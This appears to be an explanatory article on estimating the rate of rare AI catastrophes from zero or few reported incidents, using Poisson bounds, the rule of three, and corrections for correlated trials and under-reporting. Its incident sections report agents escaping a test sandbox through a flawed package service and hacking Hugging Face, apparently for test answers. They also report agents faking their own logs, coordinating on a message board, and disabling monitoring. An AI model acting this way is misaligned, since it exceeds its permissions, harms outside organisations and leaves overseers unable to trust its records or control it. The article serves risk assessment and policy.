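# Estimating the rate of rare AI catastrophes from zero or very few reported incidents

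## What has to be estimated, and what the record contains

The rate of AI catastrophes is the expected number of very large accidents or attacks involving AI systems in a given amount of operation. Nobody can calculate it directly from past cases because, as far as anyone knows, no AI system has caused a disaster of that size. Regulators, insurers and developers still need an estimate of the rate, or at least limits on it. Statisticians have methods for such cases, many of them developed for nuclear plants, aircraft and safety-critical software. These methods need a count of events and a measure of how much operation the count covers, and both are poor for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

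One count of AI incidents can include an event that another leaves out, as happened in California in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs built on AI models that act without step-by-step direction) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under Senate Bill 53, the state's frontier AI law, Mission Local reported. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the same breach and called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

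### Catastrophes and reportable incidents

The usual size threshold comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. Here, a catastrophe is a single event of that size, and an incident is any harmful or unauthorized event involving an AI system, whether or not a law requires a report.

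What developers must report under SB 53 is something else, a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, with death or bodily injury as a result;
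- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single death from loss of control is therefore reportable, although it falls far below a catastrophe. An incident that causes neither bodily injury nor catastrophic harm can be reportable only under the deception clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that amendments made to address opponents' concerns had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

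### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach began as a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off, for the test, the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetches software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials, apparently because it might hold the test answers.

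Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, in IBTimes UK, reported that the only customer content the investigators found the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI later allowed to investigate, found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local reported that agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

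Later disclosures revealed that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' production systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit further alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for two more hours.

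None of these events is known to have caused a death, an injury or a loss near $1 billion, so they fall outside the clauses on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control. The deception clause is harder to rule out. SB 53 exempts evaluations from that clause alone, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than the exclusion KQED described. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the faked logs look like deception, so the exclusion may not cover them. A developer could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased *catastrophic* risk, and it is unclear from Snow's remark which condition the state thought was missing.

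In October, OpenAI disclosed something closer to a reportable incident. Agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this in ordinary work, the evaluation exclusion would not apply, and the duty to report would depend on whether their conduct was deceptive and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer initially makes that judgement.

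In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts self-reported losses of control, not independently confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to IBTimes UK, the state also claims that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the filing. If both numbers are right, at most about a third of the incidents were public, so any rate estimated from public cases would need a correction for under-reporting.

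Even a confirmed count of 80 losses of control would not give a rate without the number of tests or hours of agent operation, which the complaint's opening pages do not include. Eighty in a thousand test runs would be a far higher rate than eighty in ten million. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*) that the scope of the problem remains unclear because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

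### Reporting duties and the missing count

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

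KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside California's SB 53, and CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), calls the two states' laws similar to California's. The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside safety auditors. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that both the state and EU regimes cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, when most of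 the 2026 events occurred.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, explains that SB 53 is partly meant to collect evidence for later policy. So far the law has yielded little that outsiders can use. Critical safety incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information.

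No California office appears to have published a count of the reports received. The state's submission page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a confidential portal and shows no total. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The number of mandated reports is therefore unknown and should not be treated as zero. The definitions may also change. State advisers proposed wider incident reporting in November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A jump in reports after such a change would not by itself mean that AI systems had become more dangerous.

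### Rate, exposure and the Poisson process

A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of operation in which an event could have happened and been recorded. For example, if a company's buses break down at a rate of 2 per 100,000 kilometres, the expected number of breakdowns for a bus with an exposure of 50,000 kilometres is 1, although the bus may well have had none or three.

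The Poisson process is the standard model for the spread around that expected number. It assumes that events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If λ is the rate and T the exposure, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For the bus, λT is 1, so the formula gives a 37% chance of no breakdown, 37% of exactly one and 18% of exactly two.

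Neither assumption is safe for AI. Some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were coordinating with one another, so it is more sensible to count the attack as one event. Counting 700 independent events would greatly inflate the estimated rate. It is also doubtful that the rate stays constant, since developers replace their models several times a year.

To apply different methods to the same data, suppose that five frontier developers each operate for three years and no catastrophe occurs. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so the exposure is 15 developer-years and the count is zero. With k = 0, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−15λ), which gives the probability of seeing no catastrophes for any assumed rate λ per developer-year.

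| Rate (catastrophes per developer-year) | Expected number in 15 developer-years | Probability of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.1% |

The last column of the table gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown rate. The 47% in the second row means that if the rate were 0.05, which for five developers is a catastrophe every four years on average, three years without a catastrophe would still occur nearly half the time. This is easy to confuse with a 47% chance that the rate is 0.05, which the table does not give.

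### Prior, posterior and two kinds of bound

Getting from the likelihood to a probability for the rate also requires a prior, the probability distribution that someone gives to the rate before taking the data into account. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

An analyst might think the rate is either 0.01 or 0.3 per developer-year and give each value a probability of 50%. The probability of 15 clean developer-years is 86% at the low rate and 1.1% at the high one, a ratio of about 77, so after such a record her probability for the high rate falls to 1.3%. A more pessimistic colleague who starts at 90% for the high rate would end at about 10%. Real priors spread over a continuous range of rates, but the arithmetic works the same way.

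The two analysts also show why a confidence bound differs from a Bayesian credible bound, although people often read both as "we are 95% sure that the rate is below this". A 95% credible upper bound is a value that the rate has at least a 95% posterior probability of not exceeding. For the first analyst it is 0.01, since she now gives that rate almost 99% probability. For the pessimist it is 0.3, because he still gives the high rate 10% probability and the bound can leave out at most 5%.

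A 95% confidence upper bound uses no prior, so it is the same for both analysts. It is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring, about 0.2 in the table. Someone who computed such bounds for many different records would get a value at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the rate in this case is below 0.2, so the pessimist can accept the bound as correctly calculated and still think there is a 10% chance that the rate is 0.3.

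### Past rate, next year's rate and the chance of an event

"The risk" of an AI catastrophe can mean any of these quantities, and a record with no reported incidents bears on each differently.

The past rate applies to the systems and safeguards in use while the record accumulated. In the invented example, it is the average rate over those 15 developer-years. The data provide direct but weak evidence about this rate.

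Next year's rate will depend on systems that may not exist yet. More capable models could raise it, and better containment could lower it. Past incident counts alone cannot show how the rate will change, so a forecast needs an explicit assumption about how much the systems have changed. Using the past rate as the forecast assumes that nothing relevant has changed.

The probability of at least one catastrophe in a period depends on both the rate, λ, and the exposure, T. Under the Poisson model it is 1 − e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.02 per developer-year, five developers together have a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year and a 63% chance over ten years. With seven developers and double the rate, the one-year chance would be 24%. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the period and the number of developers it covers.

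Uncertainty about the rate also affects this probability. After the clean record, the pessimistic analyst's average rate is about 0.04, which gives 18% when put into the formula for five developers and one year. The correct method calculates the probability at 0.01 and at 0.3, then averages the two using his posterior weights, which gives about 12%. Using the average rate overstates the chance because, at the high rate, much of the expected number of catastrophes comes from second and later ones, which don't affect the probability of having at least one.

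## What a record of zero or a few events can rule out

If no event occurs in exposure T, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/T on the rate.

### Deriving the rule of three

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They illustrate it with a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm.

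Suppose that each patient independently has the same probability p of an adverse event. The probability that one patient has none is 1 − p, so the probability that n patients have none is (1 − p)^n. At the 95% upper bound, this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. For the 100 patients, the bound is 3%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. With six patients, it gives 50%, while the exact equation gives 39%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for n above 30 and is addressed to surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths.

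For events that can happen at any time, the Poisson formula replaces (1 − p)^n. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/T.

In the invented example, the bound from 15 clean developer-years is 0.2 catastrophes per developer-year, or an average of one a year across the five developers. The clean record is therefore strong evidence only against rates above about one catastrophe a year, which few people would have expected anyway. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 per developer-year would require about 3,000 clean developer-years, or 600 years with five developers.

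The 95% confidence level is a convention. The bound falls to 0.69/T at 50% confidence and rises to 4.6/T at 99%, so the same 15 developer-years give bounds of 0.05 events per developer-year at 50%, 0.2 at 95% and 0.31 at 99%. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on driverless cars, note that carmakers sometimes use the 50% level for vehicle components. Anyone who quotes a bound should therefore give its confidence level.

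At any confidence level, the bound accounts only for chance, not for missed events, a changing rate or an overstated T. If only 5 of the 15 developer-years were relevant to the systems in question, the bound would rise to 0.6 per developer-year.

### One, two or three events

The same reasoning works after events have occurred. The upper bound is then the rate at which a count this low or lower would have only a 5% chance. With k events, and m standing for λT, the equation is

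e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

For k = 0 this is the rule of three. For higher counts a computer can solve it numerically.

| Catastrophes in the invented 15 developer-years | Events divided by exposure | 95% upper bound, general form | 95% upper bound, per developer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/T | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 4.74/T | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 6.30/T | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 7.75/T | 0.52 |

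A first catastrophe raises the upper bound by less than 60%. It also makes a lower bound possible, because even one event would be unlikely if the rate were very low. For one event, the usual two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 0.025/T to 5.57/T. In the example, that is 0.0017 to 0.37 catastrophes per developer-year. For five developers together, the range is from one catastrophe in about 120 years to almost two a year.

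After one event, the upper end of the exact 95% Poisson confidence interval for the rate is about 220 times the lower end. After ten events it would be about 4 times the lower end, but waiting for ten catastrophes is not an acceptable way to improve the estimate.

### Concorde before and after its first fatal crash

The supersonic airliner Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and had no fatal crash until 25 July 2000. That day, an Air France Concorde crashed just after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*. The crash raised Concorde's fatal crash rate from zero to 12.5 per million flights, according to AirSafe Journal, the highest of any aircraft model on its list.

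One crash at that rate implies about 80,000 flights, and other figures support this. *The Concorde's Uncertain Future*, a press article published after the crash, put the fleet's total below 100,000. After two decades of Concorde service, Doyle reported in FlightGlobal that British Airways' lead aircraft had made about 6,800 flights and the youngest Concorde fewer than 4,000. The aircraft that crashed had made 4,873. Airlines flew 14 Concordes, so 80,000 flights would average about 5,700 each, which is within that range.

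The press article gave a rate of roughly 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights for other modern jets. By simple division, Concorde had gone in one day from a perfect record to a rate eight times as high as theirs. The bounds moved much less:

| | Crashes divided by flights, per million | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the crash | 0 | 37 |
| Just after the crash | 12.5 | 59 |

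The two-sided interval after the crash runs from about 0.3 to 70 per million flights, which includes the rate of 1.5 for other jets. If Concorde had been as safe as those jets, it would have had an 11% chance of at least one fatal crash in 80,000 flights, so the crash was only modest evidence that it was more dangerous. Its clean record before the crash had not shown that it was as safe, because that would have taken about 2 million flights without a fatal crash, or about 600 years at the rate airlines flew it.

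Dividing one by the exposure up to the first event gives a figure above the true rate 63% of the time, because the event determines when the count stops. AirSafe Journal doubted that the new figure fairly measured Concorde's risk, but its reason was the small number of flights rather than this bias.

The *Concorde Accident Report* by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, lists 57 cases before the crash in which tyres burst or deflated. Six of these led to punctured fuel tanks, and none led to a fire. If the cases were comparable, zero fires in 57 gives an upper bound of about 5% for the chance of fire per tyre failure. Zero fires in the six cases with punctured tanks gives an upper bound of 39%, so the record was compatible with one in three such cases causing a fire. After the first puncture, in 1979, studies and trials led to stronger wheels and tyres, and to the conclusion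 that the underside of the wings needed no protection. The five later punctures without a fire were only weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

The upper bound after a clean record depends only on exposure. Two technologies with equally long clean records get the same bound, even if one is far safer. Quigley and Revie object to using the bound as an estimate because it distorts comparisons between risks. In an example they give with Dawson, a national audit finds that 1% of sepsis deaths were preventable. One hospital changes its treatment and then has no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The rule of three gives 3/50, or 6%, which makes the hospital look six times worse than the national figure. The comparison is unfair because the 6% is an upper bound and the 1% is an ordinary estimate.

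Multiplying bounds makes them more pessimistic still. Suppose that an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, and that each has passed 100 tests. The 95% upper bound on each safeguard's failure rate is 3%, and the product is 0.09%. If both failed 3% of the time, the chance that both would pass all their tests would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so the product is much more cautious than a 95% bound needs to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to poor decisions later. For example, an agency that ranked hazards by their upper bounds could spend most of its money on those with the least data.

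Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, wanted a method that gives a sensible figure for zero events without switching to a special rule once the analyst has seen the data. Their method chooses p so that the probability of seeing more events than actually occurred equals some value q. With zero events in n trials this means

1 − (1 − p)^n = q, so p ≈ −ln(1 − q)/n

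Setting q to 0.95 gives the rule of three. Quigley and Revie instead look for the q that minimises the maximum expected error. For each q, they consider how far off the estimate would be on average at every possible true probability and note the worst case, then pick the q with the mildest worst case. This takes a computer, but the result is close to a simple formula:

- 2/(5n) when there are no events in n trials;
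- x/n when there are x events, with x at least 1.

The first line, 0.4/n, corresponds to a q of about 0.33. The same q gives about 1.2/n for one event and 2/n for two, so x/n is a reasonable approximation from there on.

For the sepsis patients, the formula gives 0.8%, slightly below the national 1%. In another example, a hospital had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, or 0.4%. After it introduced an extra X-ray check, it had none in 125 insertions. For the new procedure, the formula gives 0.32%, while the rule of three gives 2.4%. Quigley and colleagues interpret both results as a sign that the changes reduced risk.

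That conclusion is too strong. If the sepsis risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable death in 50 patients. The chance of 125 uneventful insertions at the old rate is also about 61%. The formula is a fairer basis for comparison than an upper bound, but the two hospitals had too few patients to show any improvement.

Other point estimates are just as defensible. *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data* (Bailey, 1997) examined one already in use in explosives testing. This estimate is the failure probability that would give a clean record a 50% chance, about 0.69/n for n trials. In the invented example, with developer-years in place of trials, it gives 0.046 catastrophes per developer-year, while Quigley and Revie's formula gives 0.027 from the same data. For five developers, the first rate means a catastrophe about every four years and the second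 about every seven and a half.

### What testing can and cannot prove

The rule of three also shows how much testing a safety claim would need, and for very low failure rates that amount is impractical. Butler and Finelli worked this out at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical aviation target. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years. One failure would also leave the rate very uncertain, as the interval above shows.

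Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test long enough to rule out such joint failures would be as impractical as testing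 the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another t hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must have practically believed that claim before testing. They add that classical and Bayesian results usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

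One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 test demands without a failure could support that figure at 95% confidence, and separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection.

The target for driverless cars is less extreme but still hard to test. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure a rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would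 take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, with no deaths. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are more common, so fewer miles are needed to compare their rate with that of human drivers. Humans have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without one would be enough to bring the upper bound down to that rate. A few years of operation can therefore give a useful bound on the rate of frequent harms, but almost no information about the rate of the rarest and worst ones.

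These calculations assume that nothing is known about the system except its record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. The researcher who wrote the post had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, and he preferred to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. He still found the simple calculation useful for exposing overoptimistic claims, because it shows how little a record would prove even if every mile of it were relevant.

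## How much experience a clean record represents

The rule of three divides 3 by the exposure T, so overstating T makes the bound too low. T is easy to overstate for AI systems because many trials may involve copies of the same model and some harmful events may go unreported. An analyst has to decide what to count before correcting for either problem.

### Choosing the unit

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) defines one trial of a program as a set of actions that makes up a unit of operation, such as one demand on a nuclear reactor's protection system or one mile driven by a driverless car. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts one trial each time a car's safety monitor decides whether to intervene, rather than one per camera frame. Counting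 frames would multiply the exposure without adding any decisions that the monitor could have got wrong.

Experience with frontier AI could be measured in units such as queries, agent-hours, deployments or developer-years. Suppose that every year, each of the five developers in the invented example also releases four models, runs agents for 10 million hours and answers 100 billion queries.

| Unit | Exposure in three years | 95% upper bound per unit | Exposure in one year | Catastrophes a year at the bound |
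|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-year | 15 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Deployment | 60 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Agent-hour | 150 million | 2 in 100 million | 50 million | 1 |
| Query | 1.5 trillion | 2 in a trillion | 500 billion | 1 |

At this volume, a bound of two catastrophes per trillion queries allows one catastrophe a year, as the other bounds do. Using a smaller unit makes the rate look lower but adds no evidence of safety.

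The choice of unit matters when volume changes. If the number of queries triples every year, next year's total will be about twice the total for the whole three-year record. The bound per query would allow about six catastrophes next year, while the bound per developer-year would still allow one. Choosing a unit therefore means assuming that the risk grows in proportion to it. Agent-hours are a natural choice for loss of control, and developer-years for the theft of model weights, which probably depends more on a company's security than on its traffic. No single unit suits every kind of catastrophe, so it makes sense to calculate the bound in several units and compare the forecasts.

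How much a clean record shows also depends on the mix of uses. Salako and Zhao require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. Most queries to a chatbot could not lead to a catastrophe whatever the answer. If the dangerous share of queries doubles, the expected number of catastrophes could double even if the total number of queries stays the same. Hours of use from models too weak to cause a catastrophe should not count toward the record.

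### Copies of the same model

Even relevant trials count in full only if they are independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect others.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose that n trials come in groups of m, and that each trial has probability p of failure. The correlation between two trials in the same group is ρ (rho). It is 0 if one outcome gives no information about the other, and 1 if both always fail or succeed together. A single trial has variance p(1 − p). With m independent trials, the number of failures would have m times that variance. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ways to pair a trial with another, so the total is

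m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the inflation due to correlation. Dividing by it gives the number of independent trials that would estimate p equally well:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 1,200 agents form a single group, n and m are both 1,200. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200/120.9, or about 10. Even a million agents would count as about 10, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. If none of the 1,200 had misbehaved, the upper bound on p would be 0.25% with independent agents but about 26% with 10 effective trials.

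The breach of Hugging Face shows why this matters. Roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they were coordinating, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. We can't estimate the correlation from this one attack, though, and the 0.1 above is invented. An estimate would require many separate groups of agents, to see how much outcomes vary between groups.

The formula can also overstate the evidence from a clean record, because it only matches variances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 1,200 agents share a single outcome and a 90% chance that they act independently. The correlation between any two is again 0.1. If p were 50%, the agents would still have a 5% chance of a clean record, because there is a 10% chance that they share an outcome and half of shared outcomes are good. The 95% upper bound is therefore 50%, and adding more agents would not lower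 it.

Developers may also be correlated, since they use similar training methods and hire from one another. If the correlation between the five developers in the same year were 0.1, the 15 developer-years would count as about 11, and the bound would rise from 0.2 to 0.28. At a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 5, and the bound would be 0.6.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

An assessor rarely knows how correlated a set of tests is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what happens if she merely suspects that they are correlated. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

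(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so the chance is 1 − x for any number of tests. A system that fails slightly more often than 1 in 10,000 would then have just under a 99.99% chance of passing them all.

In Salako and Zhao's example, the target for a nuclear protection system is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessors give a 5% probability that test results are positively correlated and 5% that they are negatively correlated. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the lowest confidence that the system meets the target, given these beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. If the assessors assume the tests are independent, it rises towards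 certainty.

Confidence falls because a longer clean run makes the pessimistic explanation, that the tests are correlated, more probable. If the tests are independent and the probability of failure is above zero, a long enough clean run is very unlikely, whereas if they are perfectly correlated, a long clean run is as likely as a short one. In practice, the tests might all have been easy, or the software used to check the results might have missed failures. The calculation gives a lower bound on confidence, and an assessor with a fully specified prior may reasonably be more confident.

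Even a small probability that test results are positively correlated can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% upper bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 tests if the tests are independent. A 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises the bound to one failure in ten tests, about 2,000 times as high. Allowing for negative correlation makes almost no difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

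There are two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the system to be simple enough that it might contain no faults, in which case clean tests never reduce confidence. If an assessor starts out 70% sure that the system has no faults and gives positive correlation a 5% probability, confidence that it meets the target of 1 in 10,000 levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao do not think that driverless cars qualify, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. Frontier models are no more likely to qualify.

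The other remedy is to observe a failure. If one test fails and others succeed, the tests cannot be perfectly correlated, and enough clean operation afterwards can bring confidence close to certainty. However, each failure greatly increases the amount of clean operation needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. The remedy also doesn't work if the assessor's initial suspicion of correlation is too strong. If the failures are isolated and she initially thought positive correlation at least as probable as the system meeting its design goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however much clean operation follows.

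Waiting for a catastrophe is unacceptable, so a developer can instead look for direct evidence against the pessimistic explanations. For example, it can check that its tests include hard cases and that its monitoring detects staged misbehaviour.

### Missed reports

Some events happen and never enter the record. Suppose that each event has a probability q of being reported, independently of the others. Reported events then follow a Poisson process with rate qλ, where λ is again the true rate. Setting the chance of no reports, e^(−qλT), to 5% gives

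upper bound = 3/(qT)

If half of all events are reported, the bound doubles to 6/T. In the invented example, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 catastrophes per developer-year, or two a year across the five developers. If the same record also counted as only 5 effective developer-years, the two corrections would multiply, and the bound would be 1.2 catastrophes per developer-year.

If q is uncertain, using its average value makes the bound too low. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5. The chance of no reports is then the average of e^(−0.9λT) and e^(−0.1λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 23. The bound is therefore about 23/T, whereas using the average q would give 6/T. It is higher because a record with no reports is much more likely if reporting is poor.

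There are several ways to estimate q:

- An investigator with access to a developer's internal records can compare them with what it reported. California's figures for OpenAI's losses of control, if correct, put q for public disclosure at about a third at most.
- Two independent lists can be compared, as ecologists do when they estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing them. If journalists find 30 incidents and a regulator's list contains 12 of them, the regulator's q is about 40%. If the journalists learned of some incidents from the regulator, this figure will be too high.
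- Auditors can stage harmless incidents and count how many come through the reporting system.

An estimate of q from one kind of event may not apply to another. An accident that killed 60 people would be hard to hide, although investigators might not discover that an AI system had contributed to it. Small losses of control inside a company are much easier to miss. Agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that q could also fall as models get better at concealing what they do. If the law does not require a type of event to be reported, q for mandated reports may be close to zero, in which case the absence of such reports provides almost no evidence.

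Reports can also omit important details, such as the type of failure. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. Whether the data would distinguish the two makes no difference as long as there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. In one of their cases, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. If she also cannot rule out that one type of failure is practically impossible, no amount of clean operation will restore her confidence.

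These results assume that the number of failures is known, which is optimistic for AI incidents. If California's aggregated annual reports omit the type of event, outsiders won't know how many failures of a given type have occurred once the reports include a first serious incident.

### Events that nobody would survive to record

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore understate the risk of such events. Their main examples are natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

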